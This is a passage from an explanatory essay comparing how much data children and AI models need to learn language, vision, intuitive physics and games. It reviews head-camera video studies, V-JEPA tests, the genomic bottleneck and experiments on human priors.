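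Models trained at this scale are even further from using language flexibly. In-context learning, for example, means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models this way, but found that 100 million words were too few for the ability to develop reliably. They cite research in which the internal mechanism that supports it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the text allowed in the larger track. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at recognizing when someone breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

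Children who have heard only 6 million words by the age of five can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank contrasted them with language models in 2023, and this contrast remains the best evidence for Patel's side of the argument. A model's poor world knowledge could mean that the facts are missing from its training text, which would support LeCun's complaint about the data. A failure to learn from examples is harder to explain this way, because the examples are in the prompt.

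Some of the difference may still come from the tests. Frank warns that researchers often give models complicated reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. An adult teaching a child a board game, for example, points at the pieces and corrects mistakes. A text-only model gets none of this help, so a fair test would have to give both the same support.

### Why children get faster at learning words

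If a child needed the same number of examples for every word, vocabulary would grow in step with experience. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank tested this with parents' repeated reports of the words their children said. The reports covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model gives the probability that child $i$ says word $j$ as

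$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}, \qquad \theta_i(t)=\xi_i+\kappa_i\log(t/a_0)+\log H$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the word, $\theta_i$ is the child's ability at age $t$, $\xi_i$ is the child's basic learning efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age, and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. The important number is $\kappa_i$, because the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa_i}$. If $\kappa_i$ is 1, every hour of experience counts equally, and if it is larger, later hours count for more.

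The average $\kappa$ was between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the group of children. If a 20-month-old has a 20% chance of saying a certain word, that chance rises to 41% two months later with $\kappa$ at 10.6, but only to 22% with $\kappa$ at 1.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly each word became predictable as the data increased. The exponent was close to 1, and it remained close to 1 when he trained separate models on larger and larger samples instead of following one model through repeated passes. When he applied the same word-by-word method to the children, their exponents were again high.

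Children's advantage over language models seems to lie mainly in marginal sample efficiency, or how few examples they need to learn one more word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, which is not impressive sample efficiency. A few years later, the same child may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A single ratio for the whole of childhood doesn't show how much this advantage grows.

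The result doesn't show that earlier words make later ones come faster. In the model, $t$ is the child's age, and between 8 and 36 months children's memory and processing speed improve along with their knowledge. Language models have no equivalent of this maturation. Parents' reports of spoken words also depend partly on how well a child can pronounce them. Frank considers both maturation and "learning to learn" as explanations, and says that separating them will take more than fitting curves to vocabulary data.

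### Do sentence probabilities test what a child can do?

Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, object that models' scores on tests like BLiMP cannot be compared with children's, because young children cannot reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical. Even when asked for the plural of an invented word like "wug", children answer reliably only from about the first year of school, although they already form plurals correctly at two. A score of 80% on BLiMP therefore doesn't show whether a model knows more or less grammar than a toddler.

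Their alternative is to put models in the same position as real children. They took conversations between mothers and 12 British children aged two to three, found the places where a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, and calculated how likely 45 models were to choose each word there, given the conversation so far. They then made two comparisons:

1. Does the learner use both words with the same nouns as often as it should if it can combine them freely? This tests grammatical form.
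2. When one speaker has just said "the dog" or "a dog", how often does the other switch to the opposite word? This tests whether the learner uses the words appropriately in conversation.

The children passed both tests. They switched 22.6% of the time, close to the 21.5% for adults talking to each other. Thirty of the 45 models passed the first test, including some trained on only 10 million words, about as many as these children had heard. But two typical models trained on that many words switched about 43% of the time, as if which dog the speakers meant had little effect on their output. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion.

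The second test is stricter than it needs to be, because a model fails if its rate differs from the adults' by any statistically significant amount, however small. One version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words switched 24.7% of the time and chose the same word as the child in 90% of cases, yet it failed. So the evidence for a large deficit at 10 million words is strong, but at 100 million words the best models come close to children. Many of the models' training data probably also included these conversations, which should have made the test easier.

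Defenders of probability scores can reasonably reply that people tend to take longer to read words to which a model assigns a lower probability. This holds across languages, so the probabilities do reflect something about human expectations. They also seem to be a more reliable guide to what a model has learned about language than its answers to direct questions. Vázquez Martínez and Yang make this case themselves and use probabilities in their own tests, so they object to judging sentence pairs without a child's behaviour for comparison, not to using probabilities.

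A child choosing between "the dog" and "a dog" can see how many dogs there are, which a transcript rarely records. The model trained on 30 billion words learned to choose well without seeing anything, so sight isn't necessary for this skill. But sight may still help explain why a two-year-old needs so few words.

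## What can a model learn from the video a child sees?

A transcript of what a child hears leaves out what the child sees, so researchers have trained models on video from cameras that young children wear on their heads. These recordings allow a small-scale test of the sensory-byte comparison, because a model can learn from some of the same sights as a child.

### What the cameras record

SAYCam, the older of the two main collections, contains 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that each child wore a camera for about two hours a week. That gave 137 to 194 hours per child, or about 2% of their waking time over the period. The larger collection, BabyView, had 868 hours from 34 children in its 2025 release, an average of only 26 hours each. The total is about three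 months of one child's waking life, or 5% of the 16,000 hours LeCun counts for a four-year-old.

A model trained on either collection therefore gets far less video than a child sees. If it does badly, the cause may be the small amount of data, but if it does well, a small part of a childhood must contain enough information to learn the skill.

A head camera records where a child's head points, which is not always where the child is looking. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a study that used head cameras with 100 infants, cites eye-tracking research in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. The footage therefore usually includes what the child was looking at, and much that the child was ignoring.

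### Learning words from a head camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of SAYCam recordings from one child, Sam. They were made when Sam was 6 to 25 months old and cover about 1% of Sam's waking hours in that period. One network turned still frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same with transcribed speech. Training made the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not.

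The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four frames from Sam's videos. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reported that it chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also recognized many of the objects in pictures from other sources. But it learned only tens of words, all of them nouns for physical objects, and did no better than guessing on "hand" and "room". Two-year-olds understand about 300 words, although they have had over a hundred times as many hours of experience as the model.

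Vong's team showed that the sights and speech in one home are enough to teach a model some words without built-in knowledge of language. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *EgoBabyVLM*, which used far more video and a harder test. They trained models on 863 hours of BabyView video and tested them with about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. Each model was tested only on words from its own training data. The better of the two BabyView models scored 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Models trained on ordinary web data scored 79% to 93%.

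One likely reason is that parents often talk about things that are not in view. Lin and colleagues measured how much better the pictures fitted the words spoken at that moment than words drawn at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained the same kind of model on similar amounts of three types of data:

| Training data | Fit between words and pictures | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.01 | 53.6% |
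| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5% |

To test whether the match between captions and photographs was responsible for the score, the researchers shuffled the captions. The score fell to chance when every caption was in the wrong place, but with three quarters of them shuffled it was still 61.2%, well above the BabyView model's score. Either the speech in BabyView matches the view even less often than those partly shuffled captions matched their photographs, or something else about the footage, such as blurred frames or very short sentences, also makes learning harder.

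Children do learn words in homes like these, which supports Patel's view that current algorithms learn too little from their data. But the recordings omit some of what a child can use. A child can follow a parent's gaze, or remember a word until the object appears a minute later. Lin and colleagues suggest giving models similar abilities.

Training with pictures did not improve the models' language either. On text-only tests, a BabyView language network scored 72.4% before its training with pictures and 71.4% afterwards. BabyLM entrants had little success with captioned photographs, and video from a child's viewpoint has not worked better. Sight may still reduce the number of words a child needs, but nobody has reproduced that effect in a model this way.

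### Learning to see from a head camera

Models have learned more about vision than about words from this footage. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained general-purpose networks on about 200 hours of video from one SAYCam child, with no labels and no built-in assumptions about objects. On average, their best models reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. That is a respectable score given that the same rooms and faces appear again and again in the video.

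*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results with BabyView. Its model, BabyZWM, learns from pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It receives the whole first frame but only a tenth of the second, in small scattered patches, and has to fill in the rest. Since the first frame already contains what everything looks like, the patches mainly show what has moved.

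After training, the researchers can test the model without giving it any labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the model moves along with it. Those parts belong to the same object. In tests of this kind, BabyZWM did well on several skills:

- It judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.
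- It picked out objects about as well as some models trained on images that people had labelled, though not as well as the best of them.
- It predicted what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, with nearly 100% accuracy in most categories.

Most of this performance remained when Aw and colleagues trained the model on only 132 hours of video from a single child, about twelve days of waking life, and even when the model went through those recordings just once, roughly in the order they were made. At least for these skills, a network does not need more visual data than a child gets.

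The researchers did not test children on the same tasks, but assumed that people would be close to perfect. The model compares only two frames at a time, so it cannot keep track of a toy that goes behind a sofa. It also does not learn what anything is called.

BabyZWM's results challenge LeCun's view that predicting pixels is the wrong way to learn from video. BabyZWM predicts pixels, and it beat V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's principles, when both were trained on the same recordings. LeCun's objection applies less to the short intervals over which BabyZWM predicts, because little in a scene can change unpredictably in under half a second. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes blurry predictions when the future is uncertain, as LeCun would expect. Their testing method also suits their own model. When they compared all the models by a simpler method, BabyZWM was only about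 as good as other leading ones.

### Chicks and models in the same chamber

None of these experiments controls what the child has seen, because the camera misses most of it. Researchers can match a model's training data more closely to what a newborn chick has seen. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared chicks with vision transformers, networks that process images using the same basic design as language models.

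1. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with a screen on two of the walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees.
2. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks tend to stay near the first object they see, so the researchers counted a trial as correct if a chick spent more time with the familiar one. The chicks succeeded from all 11 new angles.
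3. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and recorded 80,000 images of what it would see.
4. They trained the transformers on these images without labels. The training made the model's summaries of frames within 300 milliseconds of each other more alike, on the principle that what is in view now is probably still in view a moment later.
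5. To test the models, they added a simple classifier and trained it to tell the two objects apart from some angles, then tested it on others.

All the transformers matched or outperformed the chicks, although the smallest scored lower than the others. Older networks with a built-in bias toward local patterns did even better. Branwen cites experiments like this one as evidence that neural networks are about as sample-efficient as animals when the comparison is narrow enough.

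The comparison isn't quite fair to the chicks, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 angles. A chick receives no labels and doesn't see the second object until the test. With a classifier that used no labels, the model still performed above chance, but the researchers don't claim that this version matched the chicks.

It is also hard to say whether the chicks or the models had more data. At ten images a second, the models' 80,000 images would last just over two hours, while the chicks had a week. But the models went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million views. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's brain processes about 430,000 images on its first day, or about 3 million in a week at that rate. The models therefore saw fewer different images but processed more in total. Either difference is small compared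 with the gap in words, which is a factor of tens of thousands or more.

This is good evidence against the idea that artificial networks are always far less efficient than brains. But it concerns a single skill, which a newborn chick acquires in days, and it doesn't show whether the same would be true of language or of planning how to clear a table.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun's hopes for video rest on the joint embedding predictive architecture. Its video version, V-JEPA, learns by hiding part of a clip and predicting an abstract description of the hidden part. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, who include LeCun, give the training objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to minimize

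$$\big\|\,p_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_{\text{visible}})\big) - f_{\bar\theta}(V_{\text{hidden}})\,\big\|_1$$

The encoder $f_\theta$ turns the visible part of the clip into a list of numbers, called features. The predictor $p_\phi$ uses these to estimate the features of the hidden part. A second copy of the encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$, computes the features that the prediction should match, and the double bars denote the total difference between the two lists.

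Since the encoder is free to leave out unpredictable details, it could go too far and describe every video with the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To help prevent this, training does not adjust the second copy directly. Its parameters slowly follow those of the first:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the target changes only slightly at each step, so the two encoders cannot easily converge on an uninformative representation.

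To test whether V-JEPA had learned any physics, Garrido and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. They showed the model pairs of videos that differed in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one video but never reappears in the other. As each video played, the model predicted the features of the next stretch, and the researchers used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. They scored a pair as correct if the impossible video produced the larger error.

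V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, and on 66% and 62% in two other tests. Untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels, and two large language models that can process video all did little better than guessing. V-JEPA did well on whether objects persist and keep their shape, but no better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

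The amount of distinct video made surprisingly little difference. A version trained on 128 hours of online tutorials, less than twelve days of waking life, still scored over 70% on every property tested in that comparison. But the researchers kept the total amount of training constant, so this version went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times. In total it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, 16 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

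### More video than any child has seen

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes this model's successor. According to LeCun, the successor trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. Su and colleagues put the figure at 1.73 million hours, which would be more than 100 times the child's total.

The extra video has not given V-JEPA 2 a child's grasp of objects. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the IntPhys test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The original V-JEPA scored 98% on the old test but 54% on the new one. V-JEPA 2 scored 87% on the old test, and 57.5% on the new one with the best settings the researchers found.

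Su and colleagues then trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam to see whether a child's own view would help. The table combines their results on IntPhys 2 with those of Bordes and colleagues. Guessing would score 50%.

| Learner | Hours of different video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, online tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA, SAYCam | 472 | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, mostly web video | over 1 million | 52% to 57.5% |
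| Adults | | 96% |

Neither training on thousands of times more video nor switching from web video to a child's view changed the score much. Infants show some knowledge of hidden objects before their first birthday, when they have been awake for about 4,000 hours. If machines fell short because they had too little visual data, V-JEPA 2 should have been far ahead of infants.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 96% comes from adults, and infants might also find these clips difficult. V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time, while the clips last about ten, so some of its failures may reflect limited memory. An hour of web video, with its cuts and captions, also differs from an hour of what a child sees.

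Prediction error may also not measure surprise at all. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) made videos of a ball above either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The error therefore seemed to reflect the violation when a ball stopped in mid-air, but it was lower when a ball fell through a solid platform than when the ball landed on it.

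Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView and checked whether its errors were larger where the impossible event happened. Early in training, measuring the error only there, instead of over the whole picture, changed which video was picked as impossible in 43 of 150 pairs of videos. Each measure identified the impossible video in fewer than half of the pairs. Further training brought only modest improvement.

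This could mean that V-JEPA 2 encodes more physics than its errors reveal. To find out, Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features, and it separated possible from impossible events on IntPhys 2 with 58% accuracy. The same features revealed changes in a video's appearance with 98% accuracy. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55% to 68% for several kinds of video model, also with trained classifiers. The models' features contain some information about physics, but accuracy on this test is far below that of people.

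### Does the prediction method make the difference?

LeCun can accept these results without giving up his main position, because he has never said video alone is enough. He thinks a model has to predict abstract features, and claims only that V-JEPA has learned "some level of common sense". On the first IntPhys test, V-JEPA was nearly perfect and the pixel-predicting model was close to chance, which supports his view.

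The advantage is much smaller on IntPhys 2, where Bordes and colleagues found that the same two types of model both scored 53.75% and V-JEPA 2 scored slightly higher. In the classifier tests by Hristov and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 scored about nine points higher than a pixel-predicting model, but *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that systems built to generate video did about as well overall as models that learn features. Predicting features may well be the better method, but so far it has not closed much of the gap between models and people.

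This reply also makes the byte count less relevant. If what matters is how a model predicts, a four-year-old's 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of sensory data show that there is plenty to learn from, but not that machines have had too little of it.

### Action and self-chosen data

Another possibility is that watching isn't enough. A child who pushes a cup feels the force of the push and immediately sees the result, whereas a model trained on video of the same push has to infer the force from the images. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to what they see, and that models need data on actions as well as images. Garrido and colleagues raise the same possibility to explain V-JEPA's trouble with collisions.

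LeCun largely agrees. His slides define a world model as a system that predicts the outcome of an action, which V-JEPA cannot do because it only observes. After training on web video, V-JEPA 2 gained a version of this ability from 62 hours of robot recordings. But BabyZWM can predict the effect of a push without any data on forces or muscle movements, so a model does not seem to need action to learn simple, immediate effects. Action may matter more for judging weight or predicting results that take several steps to appear.

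Action also lets a child choose what to see. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps. The researchers used head cameras and eye trackers to record 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys for about 15 minutes. They trained models, without labels, on small crops of the video around each point of gaze. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the toys from what the models had learned.

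| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The area where the toddler looked | 86.3% |
| The centre of the camera image | 83.8% |
| The whole camera image | 78.4% |
| Areas chosen at random | 73.6% |

Toddlers' choices of where to look clearly beat random ones, but most of the benefit came from head direction, and eye movements added only 2.5 points. In an analysis of individual recordings, models learned better from toddlers' views than from adults', probably because toddlers looked for longer at toys they were holding. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, likewise found that children's views of toys were more varied than adults' and produced better image classifiers.

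The models in these experiments benefited from recordings of the toddlers' choices without making any themselves, so at least part of the advantage of active learning lies in the data it produces. Developers could give that data to a model that only watches. The toddlers were also at least a year old, so their skill at choosing where to look may have come from earlier learning.

In theory, choosing data could reduce the amount a learner needs by far more than this. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a scale where "cold" becomes "hot". After 20 random examples, the uncertain range is about a tenth of the scale. A learner who always asks about the middle of the uncertain range halves it each time, so after 20 questions it is about a millionth of the scale. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen accepts that active learning could in principle account for the entire gap between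 people and models.

He doubts that it does, because children don't seem to choose well. They replay favourite videos and appear to act almost at random when they explore a new game or a computer. An adult who planned each step would learn much faster.

Some of the seemingly wasteful repetition in what a child sees may be useful. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the models learned better from people who looked at one toy for a long time, and a child who turns a toy around in their hands sees it from many sides. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* also argues that infants' repeated views of individual objects help them generalize from few examples. This argument applies less to replaying a video, which shows the same images each time.

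The measured benefits are also much too small to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. But they come from short play sessions and involve only one visual skill. Choice could matter more over years, because each thing a child learns affects what the child tries next. Pandey and colleagues propose a better test, in which artificial agents move around the chick chamber and collect their own training data.

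## Is the child's advantage inherited or learned earlier?

Toddlers who look for a long time at the toy in their hands may have inherited that habit or learned it in their first year. The same uncertainty applies to the rest of a child's prior. A language model usually starts with random parameters and has to get nearly everything it knows from its training data, while a child starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A common objection to the word gap is that evolution served as the child's pretraining, so counting only the words and sights of a single childhood is unfair.

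### What fits in a genome

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel answers this objection with the size of the human genome. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, too little to hold the parameters of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. He seems to have allowed a whole byte for each letter of DNA. There are only four letters, so each needs 2 bits:

$$3\times 10^{9}\ \text{letters}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6\times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

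The correction helps his argument. He estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would be almost 7,000 times the size of the genome. Much of the genome is also needed to build and run parts of the body other than the brain.

A full list of the brain's connections would not fit in the human genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so the list would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a table of all their possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, which would easily fit in its genome of about 200 million bits.

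Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It also limits how much information from evolution a child can inherit. The lives of quadrillions of animals shaped the human genome, but each child inherits at most 750 megabytes, about 120,000 times less than the text corpus cited on LeCun's Brown slide.

A few bytes can specify many connections if they encode rules instead of a list. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rules. He sees evolution and learning as two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the rules over generations and learning adjusts the connections within a lifetime. One of his examples of inherited behaviour is that closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still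 dig like their biological parents.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill can pass through a genomic bottleneck. They trained a large, ordinary network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the large one. They used these predictions as the large network's starting weights, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the large network did with only its inherited weights, on tasks where guessing would score 10%.

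| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The network played a simple shooting game almost perfectly before any further training, even with 3,500-fold compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise reports that strict compression need not hurt performance.

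These results weaken the argument from genome size, because a genome too small to list a network's weights can still generate weights that work from the start. But the brain would need far more compression than anyone has demonstrated, and a language model's parameters also store millions of unrelated facts, which no short rule could reproduce. Children plausibly inherit a rough ability to see, but not the equivalent of a trained language model.

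An inherited head start also doesn't necessarily make later learning faster. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with a higher score but then improved no faster than networks that had reached the same score from random weights. Inheritance did help with a related task. With wiring inherited from a network trained on photographs, a new network learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. But wiring inherited from a network trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes.

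### Drives and learning objectives

Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning, including the loss functions that define which errors the brain learns to reduce. He takes this idea from Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, who explained it to him in December 2025 in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Language models mostly train on one simple objective, predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects the brain has many, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages, so together they work like a curriculum.

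His main example is fear of spiders. An inherited circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows, and eventually the word "spider" alone triggers the prediction. Evolution only had to supply the flinch and a way to learn what precedes it. This kind of inheritance takes up very little of the genome. Patel compares a reward function to a line of computer code, and a thousand lines of 100 characters would fill about 0.01% of the genome.

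There is some anatomical evidence that the advantage is partly inherited. In mice, the older regions under the cortex, which produce many innate reactions, contain many more types of cell than the cortex. Marblestone thinks that innate circuits need special cell types so that the right neurons connect, whereas the cortex repeats much the same pattern throughout and learns the rest. He calls the overall idea a hunch, and a count of cell types can't show how much faster these circuits make a child learn.

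Knoche gives evidence from AI for one such drive, curiosity. Some Atari games give points so rarely that a program acting at random learns almost nothing. Agent57, which was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points, passed the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known collection. This shows that the right drive can make a hard game learnable, but not that the program learned as quickly as a person. Marblestone's account of the spider draws on Byrnes's work, but according to Knoche, Byrnes attributes most of the human advantage to a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

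### Skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that there is a strong case for evolution having helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. He says that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive, even though small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety. He doubts that evolution also explains people's ability in "language, math, and coding". Since people also learn well in domains that did not exist until recently, he concludes that they "might have just better machine learning, period".

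A better way of learning would also be inherited, and it could easily fit in the genome. Sutskever's argument is therefore about what evolution passed on, and he favours a general way of learning over knowledge of particular domains. This is a reasonable inference from coding, which is less than a century old and so too recent for people to have evolved circuits for it. The inference is weaker for language, which people have used for long enough to evolve some special circuits, and Sutskever puts more weight on mathematics and coding.

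But even a new skill builds on old ones. A student who takes up programming at 18 can already read, count and follow a recipe. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation so that people could learn them. Innate knowledge of coding can't explain fast learning in these domains, but we still don't know how much of the speed comes from a better learning algorithm and how much from 18 years of earlier learning.

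### What people bring to a video game

One way to find out how much a prior contributes is to change the task so that the prior no longer helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door. They told the players nothing about the goal. They then changed the game's appearance or controls without changing the underlying task, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

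| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 minutes |
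| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All cues about objects masked | 20 minutes |

People learned poorly in the hardest version of the game, where they could not rely on their usual assumptions. They died about 40 times on average instead of three, and their movements became almost random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay, and many players said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

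General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Being unable to tell which things were objects was worse than not knowing that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these assumptions in roughly the order of their importance. Babies have a simple notion of an object by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but they don't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. Children probably inherit at least part of the notion of an object, since it appears so early, but they must learn what keys and ladders are for.

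The experiment's figures suggest that priors explain only part of the gap between people and machines, although it is often cited as evidence that they explain the gap. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects. A learning program with a built-in curiosity reward needed about 4 million in both versions. Disguising the objects therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the hardest version of the larger game, the program would still have needed about 120 times as many key presses.

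Some of the remaining advantage could come from priors the researchers left in place. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When gravity was also reversed and the keys were scrambled, the researchers themselves could barely finish the game, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

A strong prior can also mislead. In another simple game, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

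### Giving a machine the same assumptions

The opposite experiment is to give a program human-like assumptions and see whether it learns at human speed. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did this with a program called EMPA. It starts with the ideas that the world contains objects, that some of them are agents with goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It treats learning a game as finding the rules $\theta$ that best explain the states $s$ it has seen and the actions $a$ it has taken:

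$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ limits the search to games that EMPA can describe with these ideas. With ten types of object, there are over 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> such games, but picking one out takes only about 125 bits, so a few hundred well-chosen actions can be enough. EMPA chooses actions that should be the most informative, such as touching a kind of object it hasn't touched before, and it plans by simulating the game.

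Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and beat people on about two thirds. A standard deep-learning program without EMPA's assumptions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the standard program took 250,000 steps to solve two.

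EMPA had two advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its prior was written in the same language as the games, so the correct rules were always among those it could learn. It also depended on purposeful exploration, and it failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves. The experiment therefore shows that a good prior combined with good exploration and planning is enough to learn simple games as fast as people do, but not that ordinary neural networks would do as well with the same prior.

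Recent language models provide a better test of that, because they learn their priors instead of receiving them from a programmer. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models text versions of the same type of game, with colours in place of the objects' names. The models received general hints about such games but were not trained on them. They typically took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, and most came closer to the human figure than EMPA did. Deep-learning programs that started from scratch again needed orders of magnitude more experience.

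The models solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people. They were also slower than people to win a level again, partly because some repeated their first route even after identifying a shorter one. Their training data may also have included similar games. Still, the results show that a network can learn a prior good enough for human-like speed on a new task. Learning that prior took trillions of tokens, so the results are evidence only about marginal sample efficiency.

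### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the difference between total and marginal efficiency. A 16-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already been awake for about 80,000, so the lessons make up about 1/4,000 of their waking life. At LeCun's current estimate of the visual data rate, the teenager's eyes deliver 144 gigabytes during the lessons and over 570 terabytes before them. Comparing the 20 hours with everything a self-driving system has ever trained on therefore sets a person's marginal figure against a machine's total. Knoche describes a new driver as someone "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

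Patel replied that self-driving cars have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data than even those sixteen years. According to Knoche, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles while supervising its self-driving system, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 4,000 times the teenager's waking life, which fits Patel's range, but Waymo's is only about 80 times. Neither figure measures training data, though, because a company need not train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. A driverless car must also be much safer than a teenager with 20 hours of practice, and its network must be small enough to run on the car's computer.

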